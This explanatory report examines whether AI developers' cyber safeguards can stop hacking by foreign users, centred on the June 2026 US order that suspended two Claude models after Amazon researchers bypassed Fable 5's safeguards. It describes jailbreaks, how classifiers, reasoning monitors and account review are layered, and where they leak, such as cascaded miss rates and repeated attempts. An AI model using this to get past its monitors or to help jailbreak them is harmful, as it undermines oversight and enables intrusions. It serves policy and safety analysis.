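# Can safeguards in general-purpose AI models block hacking by users abroad?

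## Models, safeguards and what counts as a foreign user

General-purpose AI models learn from very large amounts of text and program code, and can then answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, both run on such models. People use them to draft letters, summarise contracts and, increasingly, write and repair software. A model that can repair software can also find weak points in it, and some people use models to help them break into computer systems, damage them or steal from them without permission. This is called cyber-offensive misuse.

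To prevent hacking, developers train their models to refuse certain requests, screen traffic with other AI systems, close the accounts of customers who break the rules, and reserve some abilities for people whose identity they have checked. In their own country, they can also report a user to the police, who can make an arrest. The threat of arrest is much weaker abroad and often absent, so developers have to rely almost entirely on their own measures. Developers, security researchers and governments disagree about whether those measures are enough. This disagreement took on practical importance in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models.

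### What a current model can do in an attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack from start to finish. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke through.

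The cost was low. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

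Eight months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The comparison involves two developers' models and two different networks, so it doesn't give a reliable growth rate. Still, it is a large change for one year that models went from sometimes breaking through a weakly defended network to breaking through a hardened one in every attempt.

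The Zero Energy result also calls for caution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Most importantly, AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do without safeguards but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

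OpenAI does sell these models to ordinary customers, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra in September as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing every step. The company relies on safeguards to keep subscribers from using that ability.

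Real attacks have so far been less unusual than the tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and believes that AI helps attackers work faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost. But the agency says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

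### The same skills in defence

Finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting it and fixing it. Tasks like this, which serve attackers and defenders alike, are dual use. AISI has also used models for defence. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for flaws in a test version of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown fault that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but warned that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

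Safeguards are hard to design because legitimate and malicious requests often look the same. A company may hire specialists to attack its own network and report what they find, and much of what they ask a model will match what a criminal hacker would ask. Anthropic, explaining the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request can't establish either, since a user can lie about both.

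Anthropic's answer is to sort requests into four groups by how much they offer an attacker compared with a defender:

- **Prohibited use** covers work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. Anthropic means to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** covers the daily work of professional testers, such as developing a working exploit. Anthropic blocks this as well, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
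- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to let many of these requests through, but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing a known flaw or studying the logs after a break-in, should pass.

The argument over safeguards is mostly about the two middle groups, because almost everyone agrees that a public chatbot should refuse to write ransomware and should help fix code.

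### The safeguards, and which of them survive a download

*Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as stealing login details (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

A *classifier* is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. Its makers decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. If they set a cautious threshold, the classifier also blocks a range of requests that are probably harmless, called the *safety margin*. A legitimate request that a safeguard blocks is a *false positive*. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but produces more false positives. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

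The *usage policy* sets out what customers may do. Developers enforce it mainly by suspending accounts, although OpenAI may first block more of an account's requests or invite its owner to apply for vetting. *Vetted access* means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives verified defenders and business customers access to riskier dual-use abilities.

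A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. A *narrow jailbreak* unblocks one behaviour, while a *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited tasks. Developers look for both through *red-teaming*, in which they authorise people to attack the safeguards in order to measure and repair weaknesses.

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the machine the model runs on. A *hosted model* runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud partner, which can screen requests and responses and cut users off. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights (the trained numerical parameters that make up the model) and run it without the developer's supervision.

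Of the four measures, only refusal training is part of the model's weights, so only it is included when someone downloads the model, and it may not last long after that. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that people can remove the safeguards of a released model, and that nobody can recall it. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model and attach licence terms, but a person running the model in private can leave the classifier off and ignore the terms, and has no account to suspend. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add its own screening, but only for those customers. How much open-weight models weaken the safeguards on hosted models depends on how far they lag behind the hosted ones, which is currently a matter of months.

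### Four ways of being foreign

A user can be outside the home jurisdiction in at least four senses, and rules that sound alike may use different ones.

Location matters most for law enforcement because it largely determines whether the police can reach the person. A *foreign user* therefore means someone located outside the developer's home country, regardless of citizenship. For example, a student in Ohio is a foreign user of a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

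Some rules instead apply to *foreign nationals*, a category defined by citizenship. The June 2026 order was one such rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes it as covering any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* interprets its scope the same way.

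Developers sell much of their service to companies, whose employees share the access, and a rule can also classify these customers by who owns them. Under such a rule, the Chicago office of a Chinese group would count as foreign even if everyone in it were American, while an American bank's branch in Singapore would count as domestic.

The last factor is the server's location, which for years carried a good deal of legal weight in the United States. The Commerce Department, which runs export controls on goods and software with both civilian and military uses, had taken the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that view, a person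 in Brazil who types questions to a model in Virginia has received no export. The June order controlled the access itself, an approach the law firm calls novel.

A Canadian citizen who works for Anthropic in San Francisco is a domestic user by location. Her employer is American, and we can suppose that the servers she uses are also in the United States. She is foreign only by citizenship, but the order still shut out non-citizen employees like her, as Fortune (2026) reported at the time.

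Her case shows that citizenship is only a loose guide to who is beyond the law's reach. A citizenship test would exclude an engineer whom the police could visit within the hour, yet admit an American criminal living in a country that won't extradite him. Location is a better guide, but the developer can determine it only from an internet connection and what the customer says.

### What "reliably" could mean

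People who ask whether safeguards work reliably against foreign users do not all have the same test in mind.

On the strictest reading, safeguards must block every attempt, and by the developers' own account no current model would meet that standard. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that it suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that people will probably find universal jailbreaks in the future. Applied to all requests, the standard is in effect an argument against releasing capable models at all. It is easier to defend if it covers only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets such a requirement, which smaller failures would not breach: safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets.

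Another reading concerns *uplift*, meaning what the model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond existing tools. Safeguards are then good enough if they deny attackers any significant uplift, even when some forbidden answers get out. Most large developers define their internal danger thresholds in terms of uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are those same developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so each company uses its own judgement.

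The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero on the company's severity scale, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A safeguard can therefore start to pass the uplift test without improving, because other tools have caught up.

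The uplift standard has a further weakness when applied to users abroad, because its thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the thresholds generally leave out highly skilled and well-resourced groups. Many of these groups work for governments, and foreign courts are unlikely to pose much threat to them. They may gain less from a model than a beginner does, but they could do far more harm with what they gain.

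The remaining standard is that misuse should be expensive and quickly detected, even though some attempts will succeed. Anthropic adopted it for Fable 5, aiming to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch and shut down successful attacks through monitoring. It began keeping customer data for 30 days partly for this purpose. Most security works this way in practice, including at banks. But a bank's fraud team can hope for a prosecution, while a developer that catches a foreign user can usually do little more than close the account, which is a weak deterrent if a new account is cheap.

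People in the three main camps judge safeguards by different standards. Those who think layered safeguards are enough for general release look mostly at how much harder they make attacks and how well they detect misuse. Those who would limit the strongest models to vetted users want nearly complete blocking, at least for the most dangerous tasks, because even one successful attack on a power grid may be unacceptable. Those who think blocking hurts defenders more than attackers look at uplift. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal barely hinders him, while a defender who asked the same question goes without that help.

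So one finding can support opposite conclusions. According to Anthropic, the bypass behind the June order exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anyone who demands complete blocking will call that a failure. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the bypass is no cause for alarm under the uplift standard. If safeguards are judged by the effort they demand of attackers and by detection, the verdict would depend on how much work the bypass took and how soon Anthropic's monitoring would have caught someone using it for a real attack.

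## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations use its strongest models in cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access, and the company switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 came back for selected US organisations after a government approval on June 26, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, the day after the government lifted its controls.

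### Tension before the release

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. Glasswing began in April with 12 American technology and financial firms, and about 40 more US software companies joined later. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm once the government asked. The White House says it had to threaten export controls first, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

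The United States had no licensing system for AI models. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. Anthropic says its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also says the government explicitly approved the release. An administration official complained to Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead anyway. Anthropic had indeed said publicly at the launch that one was possible.

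### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch and found a way past the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Amazon has not published the report, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report. She told CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that the researchers tested three Claude models on open-source code with known flaws.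 Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed several manual steps to get their result. Moussouris thinks the result was ordinary defensive work, in which a model finds a flaw, repairs it and tests the repair.

Officials described a much bigger problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The article doesn't name the five companies or describe their tests. Moussouris's account is more detailed, but it covers only one report, which she got from the company whose safeguards were in question.

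### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, including those of Anthropic's competitors. People familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan this account. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that another source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Officials also consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls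 on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report.

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do either and that the government acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces his argument). Politico's sources in the administration remember Amodei asking for more time and information without promising to pull the model. A source close to Anthropic says that the first call contained only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. With a 90-minute deadline, officials could easily have taken a request for more time as a refusal, so the accounts are easier to reconcile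 than they look.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time. It required the company to get a government licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The regulations define a foreign person a little more narrowly than public descriptions of the order suggested. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term excludes lawful US residents as well as citizens, and includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. In principle, some immigrants could therefore have kept their access.

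Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by 10pm it had taken both models offline for all customers. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the government used export controls as its legal tool but wanted to block Americans too (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*). On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). This gives Swire's view some support, because it would be an odd reason for an order aimed only at foreigners.

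### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. But officials talked to the press mostly about the jailbreak.

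The letter was about who could use the model, whereas a jailbreak affects what any user, American or foreign, can make it do. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, an American criminal could have kept using Amazon's technique. The administration reportedly connected the two issues by reasoning that foreign adversaries could do whatever researchers in the United States could. That explains the restriction on Fable 5, but it is a weak reason for restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to chosen partners.

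Suspicions about China would explain the restriction on Mythos 5 better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was, how it gained access or how the White House found out. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak.

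Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop every developer from releasing new models. The company said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

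In response to the point about the rest of the industry, one official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before its release. Sacks wrote that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way around that weapon's safeguards a minor matter.

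Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, which was a few minor findings, while the administration judged it by the capabilities behind the safeguard. Judging only by results means waiting until someone gets something dangerous out of the model. The administration's standard is open to Anthropic's earlier objection that no new model could meet it.

Even people who share the government's fear may think the order is poorly matched to it. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, but the order covered foreign persons from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

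### Retests on weaker models

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The company lists eight models: those three, GPT-5.4, and its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

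Weaker models found the same flaws, which is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that their technique was harmless, because the flaws were simple and already known. The more important question is whether the technique would have worked on a difficult, unknown flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities of that kind, but it describes no trial on harder code.

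Anthropic says the bypass by Amazon's researchers only got the model to do a piece of routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin. If so, the margin worked as intended, because the technique unlocked a task within it but not the dangerous tasks beyond it. Confirming this would require someone independent to test whether the technique can unlock those tasks too. The government may have done this, but it has published no results.

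### A new classifier and its price

Moussouris had written in June that the behaviour in the report could not meaningfully be fixed, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Working with the government, Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to detect and block the behaviour Amazon had reported. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 takes over.

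According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in a very small share of cases the model may still give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company doesn't say how many attempts this figure is based on or how much they varied. The remaining fraction matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic's monitoring would also be more likely to detect an account with a hundred blocked requests.

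The classifier is also a narrow fix. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and that a filter tuned to one known technique doesn't stop undiscovered ones. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's own retests, so keeping Fable 5 away from this kind of work doesn't put it out of an attacker's reach.

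Moussouris was at least partly right about the effect on legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Many users had already found the model's launch safeguards too broad. Anthropic promised to reduce these false positives but did not say how common they are, so nobody outside the company can weigh the 99% against the disruption to legitimate users.

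Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this assessment. Days after the June 2 executive order, officials reportedly told the centre to stop making its model evaluations public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

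If Anthropic has reported the verdict accurately, the order is harder to understand, because the verdict covers the safeguards in place on June 12. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job (S&P Global (2026)). Anthropic has thus pointed to CAISI to defend the safeguards, and the government has pointed to it to explain the order. CAISI could have thought the safeguards excellent and the model still too dangerous to spread, but the public can't check whether it did.

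### The terms of the return

Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that organisations on an approved list no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Access now depended on the employer, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, while an American at a company off the list still could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

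He withdrew those on June 30, along with the remaining controls on Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

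Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

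None of this restricts users because they are foreign. Fable 5 returned to customers around the world, and Anthropic announced no new nationality check. The foreign partners in Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government when the controls ended. For ordinary customers abroad, the government again relied on the safeguards it had judged inadequate 18 days earlier, with one more classifier added.

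The government has not explained why that was enough to lift the order. Lutnick's public statement referred to a fresh evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models "now presented", but a classifier that blocks one technique doesn't change who can open an account. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish what had changed officials' minds. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether the government had held other companies' models to the same standard. The public record still contains no technical evaluation that would answer their questions. Even the text of the June 12 letter became public only because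 Bloomberg obtained and published a copy.

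## The case that layered safeguards are enough for general release

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models with strong hacking abilities to the public, and neither promises that its safeguards will stop every attempt at misuse. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in Fable 5, and some that unblock a specific harmful task. It therefore relies on *defence in depth*, stacking several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. OpenAI describes a similar approach for GPT-5.5, saying it wants to disrupt and slow attackers while helping defenders work faster.

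The argument for general release is that most jailbreaks will be minor, because the safeguards also block harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones. A serious jailbreak will take skill, time and many failed attempts, which leave evidence. If an attacker still succeeds, monitoring should detect it, and the company can close the account and fix the gap. None of this depends on where the user lives. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites the safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to all users.

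Anthropic is drafting a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it unlocks, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could get it. The combined scores give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can raise a level at its discretion but never lower it, and might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had uncovered a previously unknown, critical flaw in widely used software. On this view, a jailbreak that took an expert months of work and unlocks a single task is tolerable.

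### One request through OpenAI's safeguards

Suppose a customer in Lisbon asks GPT-5.5 to combine several flaws in a company's server into one working attack, and says the company hired him to test the server.

The first layer is the model's own decision whether to help. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to train its models to reason before they answer and to apply the company's policies in that reasoning. GPT-5.5's refusal training targets clearly unauthorised or destructive acts, but this customer says he has permission, so the model may well start to help. OpenAI tests this layer on deliberately difficult cases, including legitimate requests that the model should answer. GPT-5.5 followed the policy in 97.5% of the artificial cases and 92.8% of those drawn from real traffic, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 on the real-traffic cases. The overall figures don't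 separate harmful answers from needless refusals.

Meanwhile a small, fast classifier checks whether the conversation relates to cybersecurity, but not whether it is harmful. Only conversations that do, such as the Lisbon customer's, go to a slower monitor, a model that reasons about what GPT-5.5 has written. The monitor identifies which part of OpenAI's list of cyber threats the response falls under, if any, and blocks it if the risk is high. For customers outside the vetted access programme, OpenAI also set it to block large-scale automated searches for flaws and attacks that chain several exploits together. The monitor therefore blocks the response to the Lisbon customer, whether or not the customer was telling the truth.

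The monitor checks only the conversations that the fast classifier passes to it, so the two don't provide separate chances to catch an attacker. If the classifier recognised 99% of dangerous conversations and the monitor blocked 95% of those, together they would block about 94%, slightly less than the monitor could block alone. The arrangement is faster because the slower monitor can skip most traffic. The classifier's task is also easier than the monitor's, so OpenAI can make the classifier very sensitive.

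The last layer is account review. When an account's activity passes a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes have a person review it too. Reviewers look for signs of malicious intent or steady escalation towards harm, so a user in Lisbon might face no action after one blocked request but be suspended after fifty. OpenAI admits that this is "a coarse tool", because some of the accounts it catches will belong to defenders.

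### The same request through Anthropic's

Anthropic's system has a similar structure. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a *probe* screens all of Fable's traffic. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, rather than the text itself. When the probe detects a cyber topic, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it.

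To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added new attacks generated by automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because such tasks would make widespread abuse possible.

The model's own refusals matter too, but a user who claims to have permission may get further with the newer model than with an older one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. So for the customer in Lisbon, much depends on the classifiers.

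If the classifiers block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards, takes over on most of Anthropic's products. A person whose harmless request is blocked therefore still gets some help. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said this fallback happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic also matches safeguards to each model's abilities. It gave Sonnet 5, which is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

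Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently throughout its tests of Fable 5.1's hacking ability, so with the fallback, the model performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have. The company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8, and didn't publish separate hacking scores for it. That conclusion is fair for people who ask openly, but a successful jailbreak keeps the classifiers from firing and gives the attacker access to the stronger model.

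Anthropic's remaining layer is to look for misuse after it has happened. Anthropic retains customers' data for 30 days, with no opt-out, which lets staff look for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal. Forrester warns business customers that data from safety monitoring could now become visible to government. That concern is probably greater for a firm abroad, because an American company holds its data for a month.

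Later review can limit damage only if it happens before the attack is over. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest test network, so a review that begins the next morning could come too late. OpenAI's account of its enforcement gives no deadline for reviewers to act. Retention is more useful against an attacker who needs weeks or who comes back for a second target.

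### Where the classifiers draw the line

A single software flaw can turn up in all four of Anthropic's categories of cyber use:

| Category | What the user wants | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | To repair a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | To find a flaw that other models or tools could also find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
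| High-risk dual use | To write code that exploits the flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Prohibited | To use the exploit in ransomware | Block |

Anthropic prohibits some tasks that defenders also do, because attackers use them so often and the potential harm is high. Two examples are moving data out of a network and hiding from security software, which professional testers regularly practise. Taking malicious software apart to see how it works counts as benign. The scheme doesn't cover online fraud that involves no hacking, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some related topics.

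A wider safety margin stops more attackers but also blocks more honest users. In a made-up example, 100,000 people ask a model about computer security in a day, and 100 of them want to attack someone. With a narrow margin, the classifier misses 10% of the malicious requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, so 10 attackers get through and about 1,000 honest users are blocked. With a wider margin, it misses 2% and blocks 5%, so 2 attackers get through and about 5,000 honest users are blocked. Whether stopping eight more attackers justifies blocking about 4,000 more honest users depends on what those eight would have done.

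The margin is also supposed to keep most jailbreaks minor. A jailbreak makes a request look safer to the classifier than it is. A weak jailbreak helps only with requests that were already near the blocking threshold, and with a wide margin most of those are harmless. To get help with dangerous tasks, an attacker needs a jailbreak that misleads the classifier much more.

False positives also affect people who have no interest in security. paddo (2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*) points out that Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side in September. Fable scored about five points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks that had no cyber content. The two models share the same weights, so the gap is an unusually clean measure of how much the safeguards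 reduce performance for ordinary users.

### What the newer models allow

Anthropic has since begun letting customers at every access level search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It first allowed this with Opus 5 and extended it to Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Before software reaches its users, a compiler usually turns the source code into a form that machines can run but people struggle to read. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in these compiled programs.

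A company defending its own software has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. Having the source code is therefore a rough sign of legitimacy, and it is harder to fake than a claim to have permission. This sign is much less useful to a classifier when the software is open source, because anyone can download the code. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, and an attacker in any country can submit it to Fable as easily as its maintainers can.

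The September rule also uses a different criterion from the one Anthropic announced in July. It depends mostly on what form the code is in, while the July rule depended on how hard a flaw was to find. In July, the company wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't.

Anthropic's test results give this some support. In a test on open-source projects with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the newer model was no better at finding flaws than one already on general sale. But it was far better at exploiting them. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. If the new danger lies in exploitation, it makes sense to keep blocking exploitation and let people search for flaws.

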